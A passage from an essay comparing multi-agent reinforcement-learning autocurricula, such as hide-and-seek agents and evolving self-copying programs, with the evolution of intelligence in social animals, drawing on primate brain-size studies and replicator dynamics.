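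Part of the explanation is that a thief needs energy to copy itself, and stealing destroys energy. Two programs without savings start a round with 48 units between them. If a thief steals 16 units with each of its 11 writes, every write uses up 4.2 units (1 for the write itself and 3.2 lost in the theft). The total is 46.2, just within the 48 available. If it steals 32 units each time, every write uses up 7.4 units and the total rises to 81.4, so the pair runs out of energy before the thief finishes a copy. In runs without mutation, the amount of stealing did fall sharply when each theft took 32 units instead of 16.

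Programs that do not steal can also save energy from round to round and use it to run faster. In one recorded encounter, a non-stealing program began with 200 units of energy and a thief with 157. The thief stole immediately, but the other program's first instruction overwrote the start of the thief's code. The thief stole again and pulled ahead in energy. The other program still inserted code that sent the thief to a stop instruction, then began copying itself over the thief.

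However, waste cannot be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues made stealing easier to evolve and varied how much of the stolen energy was lost. Thieves made up 21% of the population when three-quarters was lost and 20% when only a twentieth was. The size of each theft had no consistent effect either. Thieves made up 31% of the population when each theft took 16 units, 8% at 24 units and 30% at 64. If starvation alone kept thieves in check, they should have been rarest when each theft was largest.

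The researchers therefore built a simpler model to test whether the timing of copying matters. Suppose a thief and a cooperator each have 10 units of energy, and the theft leaves them with 13.5 and 8. If copying depends on their energy after the theft, the thief's chance of copying itself over the cooperator is 13.5 / 21.5, or about 63%. If it depends on their energy before the theft, the chance is 50%, because both still have 10 units. Thieves took over the population under the first rule and cooperators did under the second, although the payoffs were the same.

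When agents inherited the timing of copying along with their strategy, cooperators took over if two thieves together lost energy or broke even. Cooperators kept a substantial share of the population even if two thieves gained energy. This supports the researchers' view that cooperation depends on how theft and copying evolve together. But the researchers wrote the timing rules into the simple model themselves, so it shows what could protect cooperation, and the machine-code programs may also rely on something else.

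A change in the rules can also let stealing spread, even when theft is wasteful. In one variant, programs could share energy as well as steal it, the program with more energy always went first, and programs with large reserves received no free energy. With thefts fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population under one method of deducting energy for instructions, while sharing spread under another.

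### What neighbours add

In other runs, the programs were placed on a grid and interacted only with their four neighbours, so copies often interacted with copies. Stealing stayed rare with both neighbours and strangers. But with neighbours, the programs became more alike, and their code scored higher on a measure of structure that compares how varied its bytes are with how far they can be compressed. Jha and colleagues interpret the higher score as greater complexity, but the score also rises when a population contains many copies of one program, so some of the increase may reflect uniformity.

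Interacting with neighbours made more difference when some places supplied more energy than others. When programs were paired at random, populations remained simple and low in energy. When programs interacted with their neighbours on a grid, efficient copiers appeared first in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. With local partners, programs can improve where energy is plentiful before their descendants have to cope with scarcity.

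The most direct test of ability used arithmetic. Each program received a random number and could earn energy by working alone, adding a fixed number of its own, or by solving a joint problem, adding its partner's number, which took more instructions. The rewards again formed a prisoner's dilemma. If both programs solved the joint problem, each earned 6 times the usual 24 units, and if both worked alone, each earned 5 times that amount. If they chose differently, the one that worked alone earned 7 times the usual amount and the other earned twice the usual amount.

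When free energy was scarce, the programs came to favour the joint problem. Stealing rose and then fell. Programs that met their neighbours solved the joint problem more often than randomly paired ones, so interacting with neighbours improved performance at a task other than copying and theft. The ability was still modest, since the task was only to add two numbers and the researchers had chosen both the problem and its rewards. It also depended on each program reading its partner's number directly. When the programs had to evolve their own way of passing the numbers, they solved far fewer joint problems and more solo ones.

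## Does social life make animals intelligent?

The experiments so far show what simulated agents do under social pressure, but they cannot show that such pressure made real animals clever. That premise in the case for autocurricula comes from biology, largely from Humphrey's suggestion that intellect evolved for dealing with companions, and biologists still disagree about it. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen and 25% of its glucose. Natural selection should remove tissue that uses so much energy unless it helps an animal survive or reproduce, so biologists want to know which problems make a brain worth the energy it uses.

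### Evolving networks that play social dilemmas

*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) tested whether social dilemmas alone could favour larger brains. The study simulated populations of 50 small neural networks. In each generation, every network played every other over many rounds, and the networks that did best left the most offspring. For each of two games, the study ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations.

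One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other was the snowdrift game, which takes its name from two drivers stuck behind a drift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. A player's points in each round were:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Defects while the other cooperates | 7 | 8 |
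| Cooperates while the other defects | 1 | 2 |

If players met only once, nobody would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting, so about 23% of moves would still be cooperative.

Each network received both players' points from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could evolve up to ten nodes that combined information and up to ten that stored earlier results as memory. A network with none of these nodes repeated its inherited first move in every round. Mutations added and removed nodes. Each node reduced the network's fitness, so a larger network could spread only if its extra nodes gained enough points to outweigh this penalty.

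The points for the prisoner's dilemma show when this is likely. If everyone always defects, they all earn 2 a round, and a lone network that responds to its opponent's behaviour has nobody to cooperate with. But if several networks play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, they earn 6 a round from one another and only slightly less than 2 from defectors. The benefit of their extra nodes can then outweigh the penalty for having them. Once nearly everyone cooperates, however, a simple network that always cooperates also earns 6, without that penalty. Simple cooperators spread, and then a defector can earn 7 from each of them.

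The simulated populations went through these cycles. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected from single meetings. The populations then contained both cooperators and defectors, and a network gained most from responding differently to the two.

Larger networks could exploit others as well as cooperate with them, so cooperation did not simply rise with network size. Some cooperated at first and then switched to defecting, and some answered each defection with two of their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average (a correlation of −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1). In the snowdrift game, the correlation was almost zero (0.009). In both games, larger networks made the level of cooperation more variable and allowed it to reach higher peaks.

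There were also signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks grew stronger as responsive strategies became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and similar cooperative strategies had this effect only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was less common, less generous responsive strategies drove the growth in network size.

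This simulation reproduces Humphrey's ratchet on a small scale. The networks had only one social task and could not grow beyond 20 of these nodes, so the simulation cannot show how far the arms race would have gone. The number of nodes also measures a network's potential ability rather than its performance. McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can evolve to help one another unconditionally, which requires no memory of past behaviour.

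### The energy cost of a human brain

McNally and colleagues asked whether social life could favour a larger brain. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, asked what would produce a brain of human size, using energy requirements estimated from real bodies. He extended a model he had published with Andy Gardner in 2018. A kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. A woman's 1.3-kilogram brain therefore needs about 270 kilocalories a day.

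The model follows females as they grow. Inherited traits determine how much of the available energy goes to the brain, the rest of the body and the follicles that determine fertility at each age. The brain supports skills, which a female uses to obtain energy. She may face four kinds of challenge: foraging alone, foraging with a partner, outsmarting another individual, or joining a partner to outsmart another pair.

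González-Forero could reproduce the adult brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species by varying the mix of challenges, the returns from learning, and the way partners' skills combined. Getting from an australopithecine brain to a modern human one in the model required many more challenges that individuals faced alone, far fewer cooperative ones, and weakly diminishing returns from learning, meaning that skilled adults continued to benefit from further learning for longer.

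Competition between individuals started arms races in brain size, but these did not lead to stable human-sized brains and bodies once the model included the energy that brains need. A likely reason is that a larger brain stops being an advantage when rivals have one too, but still uses more energy. Cooperation favoured smaller brains, the opposite of what many social theories predict, because individuals could rely on their partners' brains to solve ecological problems.

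The 2024 version also followed the changes over evolutionary time. In it, selection acted directly on the number of follicles, not on brain size. Hard ecological problems and weakly diminishing returns linked the two during development, so inherited changes that gave females more follicles late in development also enlarged their brains.

This is the most serious theoretical challenge to the social account, but it does not make social life irrelevant. González-Forero raises the possibility that learning may remain useful for longer because skilled adults can draw on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, although the model does not simulate culture. If so, humans needed companions more as a source of knowledge than as rivals. The model also leaves out managing relationships and manipulating information. Partners contribute skill, but nobody has to work out whom to trust, which was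 almost the only problem McNally's networks had to solve. The two models are therefore compatible. Social dilemmas can make some extra neurons worthwhile, even though the kinds of competition and cooperation that González-Forero modelled do not make a human-sized brain worthwhile.

### Diet and social life across species

Biologists can also compare living species to see which ways of life go with large brains, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) studied 128 primate species. Body mass alone explained 80% of the variation in brain size. Adding diet, mating system and group size raised this to 87%, which is about a third of the remaining variation.

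Leaf-eaters tended to have smaller brains for their size. Mating systems also made a large difference. In some primates, a male's range overlaps with those of several females, while in others, several males and females live and mate in one group. Among species that were not specialised leaf-eaters, the model projected brains three times as large under the group system if each arrangement had lasted for all 73 million years of the primate family tree. But a doubling of group size was associated with a 2.7% decrease in brain size, which Grabowski and colleagues attribute to lemurs and their close relatives.

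A similar comparison a year earlier had produced the opposite result for group size. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) compared 83 primates, and its estimate implies that doubling group size goes with a brain about 3% larger. But models that used only diet and other ecological factors fitted the data better than models that used only social factors. The number of food types a species eats appeared in all the best models of whole-brain size, while group size appeared in only one.

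Social factors predicted the size of the neocortex, the part of the brain that the social brain hypothesis emphasises, even less well. In 52 primate species, the best model included diet and the area over which animals range, along with lifespan and weaning age, but no social measure. Doubling that area was associated with a neocortex about 8% larger.

Chambers and colleagues also studied 85 carnivores and found no support for the social brain hypothesis, which counts against a social explanation that covers all mammals. Ecological factors did not clearly explain whole-brain size any better. In the best models, the only reliable predictor was the number of offspring a female has each year, and species with fewer offspring had larger brains. Range size did help predict the size of the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement.

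Some researchers look for an answer in particular parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (Bouret, Paradis and colleagues, 2024) analyzed brain scans from 16 primate species, including humans. It used daily travel distance as a proxy for ecological demands and population density as a proxy for social ones. An increase of one standard deviation in travel distance was associated with an increase of 0.42 standard deviations in whole-brain size, compared with 0.35 for density. For the frontal pole, a region involved in thinking about thoughts, the figures were 0.36 for travel distance and 0.38 for density.

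This suggests a slightly greater social influence on the frontal pole, but the evidence is weak. The result for density stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out any one of three species. Frontal pole size was also so closely tied to total brain size that neither factor predicted it once the researchers controlled for the whole brain. Population density is also a rough measure of social demands, since it may partly reflect how much food an area provides.

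Grabowski and colleagues list 17 earlier studies of primates, some of which linked brain size mainly to diet and others to group size. The disagreement comes partly from the data. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared records for more than 1,000 bird species and found that brain and body sizes differed substantially between datasets. Social and ecological demands also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, looked for patterns in primate behaviour, most of the social and ecological measures merged into a single dimension.

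Evidence from other animals is also mixed. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) counts against a social explanation, while *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025), which compares wild fish within a species, supports one. In *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) recommend comparisons within species because the results of comparisons between species conflict so much. Members of one species usually differ less in diet and ancestry than members of different species do. But a social upbringing might enlarge a fish's brain during its life, so a difference between individuals does not show that social life caused larger brains to evolve.

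The broadest review, *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), combined 584 results from 103 studies of animals in 17 orders. It found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between species, within species and during development. The support was similar whether researchers had measured brains or tested performance, so it does not depend entirely on treating brain size as intelligence. This is good evidence that social life and cognition are linked, but it does not show whether social life mattered more than finding food.

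### Why group size is a poor measure

Many of these studies use group size to represent how difficult social life is. In *The meaning of social complexity*, Lein, Aprili and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a model where they knew everything about each species. Two animals meet over a resource, and each either fights for it or gives way. If both fight, the stronger one wins, but the fight may harm both. If only one fights, it takes the whole resource, and if neither does, they share it.

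An animal in this world can see its opponent's strength but does not know its own, so it relies on memories of past fights. If it remembers beating an opponent at least as strong as the one it now faces, it should fight. If it remembers losing to one that was no stronger, it should give way. With no useful memory, it chooses at random. A larger memory leads to better choices but uses more energy.

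Lein and colleagues simulated the evolution of memory in 200 species that differed in only three ways: the size of the group, the number of members each animal dealt with, and the number of encounters it had in its life. Across all 200 species, memory increased with each of these. But the researchers then imagined biologists who had studied only some of the species:

| Species studied | Social measure | Relationship with memory |
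|---|---|---|
| 40 with the fewest encounters | Group size | None |
| 100 with at least 16 partners each | Number of partners | None |
| 28 with either many partners and few encounters, or the reverse | Number of encounters | Negative |

Social life had caused every difference in memory, yet all three imaginary studies would have counted against the social hypothesis. Group size mattered only when animals met often. Beyond a certain number, additional partners made little difference. Lein and colleagues could not find a formula for social complexity even though they had written all the rules of this world.

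They therefore propose defining a social environment as more complex if an animal needs more brainpower to do equally well at a task that affects its reproduction. By this definition, a huge insect colony may be quite simple for its members, because a worker with a specialised job may have less to work out.

A weak link with group size is therefore poor evidence against the social hypothesis. But the argument also limits the evidence in favour, because a good fit is only tentative support if researchers try many social measures and keep whichever best predicts brain size. For example, one of the main results for monkeys and apes in the study by Grabowski and colleagues reversed when the researchers considered mating systems without diet. With diet included, brain size grew fastest in species in which one male lives with several females, but without it, brain size grew more slowly in those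 species than in species in which several males and females mate together.

### Diet as a limit on brain size

Defenders of the social brain hypothesis reply that it was never only about group size. In their 2017 review, Dunbar and Shultz argue that the difficult part is keeping a group together when its members have different needs. Herds of hoofed animals often break up because some want to rest while others still need to feed. Monkeys that stay together have to restrain themselves, and harassment within the group can reduce females' fertility. Many form grooming partnerships that protect them. A monkey may then hold back from attacking a weak rival because the rival has powerful allies, even if those allies are out of sight.

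Dunbar and Shultz expect brain size to rise steadily with group size only in monkeys and apes. In other mammals and in birds, they expect larger brains in species that form lasting pairs. They report that birds that pair for life have larger brains than birds that find a new mate each year. Their account is consistent with the lack of a link between brain size and group size in carnivores.

The structure of primate relationships gives some further support to social explanations of intelligence. In *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks*, MacLaren, Meng and colleagues (2024) used records, mostly of grooming, to calculate how easily cooperation could spread through the social networks of 17 species. For selection to favour helping, the recipient must gain more than about 5 times what the giver loses in the bonobo network, and more than about 11 times in the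 chimpanzee network. Overall, species with larger brains tended to have networks that made cooperation easier.

The comparison did not control for shared ancestry and included only one group for most species. Bonobos and chimpanzees also had the same relative neocortex size in these data, so neocortex size cannot explain the large difference between them. The link also does not show whether cooperation favoured larger brains or larger brains made such networks possible.

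Dunbar and Shultz make the defenders' strongest argument in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), where they object to studies that treat diet and group size as rival causes of brain size. Suppose predators force monkeys to live in larger groups, and larger groups favour larger brains. The monkeys then need richer food to fuel those brains. Diet will correlate with brain size across species, even though richer food only made the growth possible and group living caused it. Diet can also limit group size. Colobus monkeys need so much time to digest leaves that they have too little left for the grooming that would hold a large group together.

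This is a fair criticism of studies that only ask whether diet or group size is the better predictor. It also fits the result for leaf-eaters, since Grabowski and colleagues suggest that a large digestive system may leave less energy for the brain. But by the same reasoning, group size might also be a result of something else. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021) describes a long-standing account in which food, predators, infanticide and competition for mates, rather than brain size, determine the size of primate groups.

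The defenders support their order of causes, from predators to groups to brains, with path analysis. This method compares possible chains of cause and effect with the correlations between species, but it cannot replace an experiment. If they treated every effect of diet as a limit on brain growth, no such comparison could be evidence against their view. A better test would be to add alliances, harassment and the danger of leaving the group to a model like González-Forero's. This could show whether the benefits of such relationships make up for the extra energy a larger brain needs.

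### A partial explanation

Social life can favour greater intelligence, as McNally's simulations show, and the two are linked in many kinds of animal. The stronger claim, that social life was the main cause of intelligence, has much less support. It is weakest when it relies on rivalry alone, because arms races did not produce human-sized brains in the one model discussed here that used measured energy requirements. It has more support if social life includes lasting relationships and learning from others, but researchers have not separated their effects from those of having to find food.

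Biology therefore supports training agents among other learners, but it doesn't suggest that rivals alone would be enough to make them intelligent, because the animals in these studies also had to feed themselves in a difficult environment, and larger brains used more energy.

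## How closely does the training match the pressures on social animals?

The best argument for the comparison is that, under certain conditions, the same equation describes how a behaviour spreads through an evolving population and how a single agent learns to prefer it. But the usual training methods depart from that equation, and the equation leaves out most of what makes an animal's life social, such as relatives and familiar companions.

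### One equation for evolution and learning

Suppose animals inherit one of several strategies, and each animal leaves offspring at a rate equal to its payoff u. The number of animals with a given strategy then grows in proportion to u, while the whole population grows in proportion to the average payoff ū. A strategy's share of the population, x, rises if its numbers grow faster than the total:

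dx/dt = x(u − ū)

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population, x, grows at a rate equal to x times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the population's average payoff, ū. If 10 animals in 1,000 have a strategy worth 1 and the rest have one worth 0, then x and ū are both 0.01, and the first strategy's share grows at a rate of 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099.

In a social setting, a strategy's payoff depends on what others do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the classic case of hawks, which fight over food, and doves, which give way. Two doves share food worth 2 and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks average −1 each because they injure one another. When hawks are rare, they earn nearly 2 each and spread. Once they make up half the population, both strategies earn 0.5 and the proportions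 stop changing, although each animal would earn twice as much if all were doves.

Now let x be the probability that a single agent chooses a certain action. Under Cross's rule, an early and very simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent makes an action more likely after it pays off and scales down the others. If the agent chooses the action and earns u (between 0 and 1), x rises by αu(1 − x), where α is the step size. If it chooses another action and earns u′, x falls by αu′x. Averaged over everything the agent might choose, the change in x is

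αx(u − ū)

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. With payoffs of 1 and 0, an α of 0.1 and a better action that the agent chooses 1% of the time, x rises by 0.099 on one try in a hundred and otherwise stays put. The average change is 0.00099, or 0.1 × 0.0099.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, compared learning with biological evolution. An agent that learns by Cross's rule in many tiny steps follows the replicator equation over any fixed period, and not only on average. Their broader learning model did so only under certain conditions. Otherwise, it also showed probability matching, where a learner tends to choose each option about as often as it is rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

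The parallel extends to mutation. Garrido-Merchán describes a result showing that when agents always keep some randomness in their choices, their learning follows the replicator equation with an extra term. This term pushes all the probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps reintroducing rare types. Learning and evolution can also both fail to settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the three shares in the replicator equation go round a closed loop for ever, whether they are shares of a population or one agent's probabilities.

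The similarity is real, but it covers only selection among strategies that already exist. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, because its growth rate is multiplied by its share. The equation can describe how ramp use spreads once some agents are doing it, but not how an agent first comes to try it. It supports the comparison between learning and natural selection, but it doesn't show that either will keep producing new strategies.

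### Why rare strategies spread slowly in ordinary training

Many current agents, including the hide-and-seek agents, learn by policy gradients instead of Cross's rule. The network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then moves the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows where an ordinary policy gradient departs from the replicator equation. To follow the equation, each action's score would have to change at the rate u − ū, where u is the action's expected payoff and ū is the agent's average payoff. Under an ordinary policy gradient, the score changes at the rate x(u − ū), where x is the probability that the agent chooses the action. The score of a rarely chosen action therefore rises slowly, however good the action is.

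For a choice between two actions, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, give a formula for how fast x changes. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and a step size of 1, the rate is 2x²(1 − x)², compared with x(1 − x) under the replicator equation:

| Share of the better strategy | Replicator rate | Policy-gradient rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
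| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.016 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 500 |

A good strategy at 1% therefore spreads about fifty times more slowly. The difference shrinks as the strategy becomes common, so the rise from 1% to 50% takes about twelve times as long (54 units of time instead of 4.6). A larger step size would not remove this disadvantage, because it speeds up common strategies by the same factor.

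With three options, a mediocre option can delay learning of the best one. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, simulated options worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which the agent at first chose 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Under the replicator equation, the best option would gain on the second best from the start, because the difference between two options' payoffs alone determines how fast the ratio of their shares changes. Under the policy gradient, the second best initially gained more because the agent chose it more often. The agent came to favour it, and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

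The handicap is especially harmful when a rival changes its strategy. Hennes and colleagues tested this in matching pennies, in which the learner wins if it shows the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner hardly ever played tails, so it was slow to start playing it. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the learner's shortfall, compared with playing tails throughout, grew in proportion to the length of the game. For an older method that matches the replicator equation in this setting, the shortfall stayed constant.

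Hennes and colleagues corrected this by changing one line of the algorithm to remove the extra x. Their agents then became harder to exploit in three card games, even when the payoffs reversed during training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores, recovers the replicator equation exactly. Mei and Osband instead reduce the influence of actions that do worse than average, especially rare ones. They prove that this gets an agent out of the trap faster in simple problems, but they give an example where it fails because one network has to handle several situations.

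The fifty-fold figure applies to a single choice with known payoffs. In hide-and-seek, surfing took many actions in a row, and practice in one situation changed the network's behaviour in others, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how much sooner surfing would have appeared under another learning rule. The calculation does show a weakness of exploration by exploitation in ordinary training, which is that a rival can make a new strategy valuable long before the agent uses it often enough to learn much from it. This should affect how quickly agents gain abilities, but it is no reason to expect different motives.

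### Nine features compared

The replicator equation takes payoffs as given, whatever their source. The table below compares social animals with the hide-and-seek agents in other respects. The last column is a judgement about whether each difference should affect what the agents can do or what they might come to seek and avoid.

| Feature | Social animals | Hide-and-seek agents | Should matter for |
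|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimised | Reproduction, with no designer | A reward that the designers chose | Motives |
| What changes | Genes, across generations | Network parameters, within one run | Neither |
| Larger brain | Uses more energy | Free, but the size is fixed | Ability |
| Death and inheritance | Genes survive, but most learning dies with the animal | No deaths, and all experience goes into one network | Both |
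| Relationships | Often last for years between known individuals | None between recognisable individuals | Both |
| Leaving or changing sides | Often possible, but risky | Impossible | Both |
| Kinship | Partly shared interests | Identical interests within a team, opposite ones between teams | Motives |
| Bodily needs | Food, water, rest and safety | None | Motives |
| Problems faced at once | Many | One game | Both |

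### Reproduction, death and the cost of a brain

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, but an animal doesn't need to want offspring. It can inherit tendencies to eat, flee and stay near its companions because these helped its ancestors reproduce. In hide-and-seek, the designers rewarded agents directly for staying hidden or finding others. An arms race can start in either case, since it only requires one side's success to depend on what the other does. The difference matters more for motives, because the hide-and-seek agents didn't need anything like hunger or attachment to link their daily behaviour to a distant result. The capture-the-flag agents are somewhat closer to animals because their internal rewards evolved.

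The difference between changing genes and changing network parameters should matter less. Evolution slowly shapes what animals inherit, and animals then learn quickly during their lives, whereas a hide-and-seek agent's training has to serve as both processes. But trained agents can also have separate slow and fast processes. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned slowly in training and then adapted quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

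When an animal dies, any skill it discovered is lost unless a companion has copied it. The hide-and-seek agents pooled their experience, so a trick that worked for one hider could influence every hider after the next update. Sharing experience this way makes skills easier to accumulate, but it removes the reason to watch and imitate others, which is one of the main advantages of living in a group. A hider that was caught also started another game afterward. Nothing in its training distinguished a permanent loss from a temporary one, so there was no particular pressure to develop anything like a fear of death.

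Training is clearly easier than nature in only one respect, the demands of having a brain. The hide-and-seek network stayed the same size throughout training. The researchers paid for the computing, and the agents lost no reward for using it. González-Forero's model, by contrast, included the energy that brains need, and arms races in it did not lead to stable human-sized brains. Without that energy demand, an arms race between agents can continue where one between animals might have stopped. This helps engineers who want capable agents, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that rivalry could have made large brains worth their energy in nature. The fixed network size also rules out the runaway growth that Humphrey's ratchet is supposed to explain.

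### Companions, relatives and the freedom to leave

A baboon deals with the same companions for years. A hide-and-seek agent observed the others' positions, movements and teams, but nothing that identified an individual it had met before. Its network was also designed so that the order in which it received information about the others made no difference. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that an animal in a lasting relationship gains by predicting its companions and by being hard for them to predict, which could drive an arms race in social understanding. Hide-and-seek puts hardly any pressure on agents to remember who did what. That alone could leave them without this ability, and without any lasting tendency to favour or avoid particular individuals.

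A hider also could not change sides or leave a poor teammate for a better one. The only way out that hiders found was to run off into the distance, and the designers blocked this. Animals can often move to another group or choose other partners, although predators may make this dangerous.

Russell and colleagues show how much the freedom to leave a partner can change what agents learn. Their agents play prisoner's dilemmas in which a partner's cooperation is worth b and defecting (being selfish) adds c to an agent's own payoff. If agents always keep their partners, or always switch, they learn to defect. They can learn to cooperate if a pair stays together only after both cooperate. Defecting still gives a higher payoff in any one round, but cooperating gives an agent a better chance of keeping a cooperative partner.

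This works only if the partners differ enough. When agents meet for two rounds, cooperation rises if

b × Var > 2c

where Var is the variance in how often the agents cooperate. If b is 10 and c is 1, the variance must exceed 0.2. A population in which half the agents cooperate 5% of the time and half 95% just passes, with a variance of 0.2025. If the two halves cooperate 25% and 75% of the time, the variance is only 0.0625 and cooperation falls. Longer encounters make the condition easier to meet, although cooperation does not become universal in the model. Oddly, over two rounds it works just as well to keep only pairs in which both defect, since a defector then risks getting stuck with another one.

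The result implies that if all the agents in self-play are copies of one policy, leaving a partner achieves nothing, because the agents don't vary in how often they cooperate. Letting agents leave their partners in a game like hide-and-seek would therefore do little unless the agents also differed, for instance because they had separate networks or some were saved older versions.

Kinship gives animals a range of partly shared interests. In hide-and-seek, teammates always received the same reward and opponents the opposite one, so no agent had to weigh its own success against a teammate's. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* argues that earlier work in general has this problem, because fixed teams lack the social intricacies of evolution. Experiments by Rosseau and colleagues, which put kinship into the reward, suggest that kinship mainly affects whom an agent helps. Its effect on ability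 is less certain, and McNally and colleagues suggest it could even be negative.

### Hunger, fatigue and other problems

The hide-and-seek agents never ate, slept or got tired. An animal's needs compete, so a monkey that spends the morning guarding its rank has less time to feed. Some other experiments include something like food. The traders in Fruit Market lost reward when they went hungry, and the self-copying machine-code programs could not run without energy. But a hunger penalty is just another term in the reward. The important difference may be that an animal has several needs, which rise and fall separately, and has to decide which is most urgent. Having to make that choice is a plausible source of lasting motives, and a game with one constant aim doesn't require it.

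An animal also has to find food, avoid predators, raise young and deal with rivals, all with the same brain. Hide-and-seek changed the layout from game to game, but the problem was always to see or avoid being seen. This narrow range of problems is probably the most important difference for ability. Agents trained on XLand's millions of tasks handled a much wider range of unfamiliar games than the hide-and-seek agents faced, and in González-Forero's model, brains reached human size mainly through hard ecological problems. The difference matters for motives too, since an agent that plays only one game has no use for a disposition that applies outside that game.

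### More like predator and prey than life in a group

These differences suggest that hide-and-seek involves the wrong kind of rivalry to represent social life. Seekers and hiders gain nothing from each other's presence, so a seeker never has a reason to spare a hider. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues illustrate arms races with cheetahs and gazelles, each of which has to become faster because the other does, and the six phases of hide-and-seek follow much the same pattern. Humphrey's apes, by contrast, had to outmanoeuvre companions they also needed, and a win that broke up the group would have harmed the winner too.

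Arms races between predators and prey often produce speed, armour or camouflage instead of greater intelligence. If hide-and-seek resembles predation, the agents may have learned to use ramps and build shelters as much because the arena contained movable objects as because they were rivals. In that case, the result also provides little evidence about the more specific claim that living with companions made animals clever.

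The comparison with predators is imperfect because the hiders also worked together. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, during the preparation phase than a single hider did, so they had learned to divide the work. But their cooperation involved no conflict, since teammates had nothing to gain by letting one another down.

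The other difference is that hiders and seekers shared one network in the main experiments, as if one brain had learned to live as both a cheetah and a gazelle. This has no counterpart among animals, but it isn't a serious objection, because Baker and colleagues also saw all six phases when hiders and seekers had separate networks.

The researchers compared hide-and-seek with competition between organisms in general, citing a 1979 paper by Dawkins and Krebs on arms races within and between species. They did not present the game as a model of life in a group, so the objection applies mainly to anyone who uses it as evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis. Among the other experiments, the shared orchard and Fruit Market come closer to mixed interests, and others add either kinship or partner choice. None of them combines companions that agents recognise, a reason to stay with them and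 a chance to leave.

### Is mutual adaptation enough?

Defenders of the analogy can reply that it never required a detailed match. Leibo and colleagues apply the idea of an autocurriculum to any "adaptive unit", and they cite Börgers and Sarin in support of their view that many of the principles are the same whether units adapt mainly through evolution or learning. Their examples even include early photosynthesising organisms, which released oxygen into the atmosphere and so changed the conditions for everything that evolved afterwards. On this view, an autocurriculum needs only units that keep changing the problems other units face, so the units need not have hunger, relatives or long-term relationships.

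Hide-and-seek had almost none of the social features in the table and still produced six rounds of adaptation, so the features it lacked aren't necessary for an autocurriculum to start.

But the reply also weakens the comparison with animals. Mutual adaptation is extremely common, occurring between parasites and their hosts, flowers and insects, and even two players of rock-paper-scissors, and it seldom leads to anything like a primate's intelligence. If trained agents share nothing else with social animals, the intelligence of apes gives little reason to expect intelligent agents. To use apes as evidence, the defenders would have to identify which features of apes' lives led to their intelligence and include those features in the training.

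Researchers can test the features separately, as Baker and colleagues did when they gave the agents their own networks and checked whether the phases still appeared. Similar experiments could let hiders recognise one another, let them join the seekers for a share of the reward, or reduce their reward for every extra parameter they use. If one of these changes led to new abilities that also helped an agent when it was alone, that would be better evidence that social pressures can produce intelligence than more examples of agents locking boxes.

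## Did the agents come to think like animals?

Hide-and-seek puts agents under few of the pressures that social animals face, but the agents might still have come to think like animals. Watching them play cannot show whether they did, because a seeker could use a ramp without understanding what ramps are for.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals, and their methods suggest what to look for. An agent that thinks like an animal should cope with problems it has not practised, and should still succeed when an experimenter removes simple cues it could rely on. It should also have trouble with the same problems as animals, because a system can reach the right answers by a different process, as a pocket calculator does when it adds numbers differently from a child.

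### Five tests for the hide-and-seek agents

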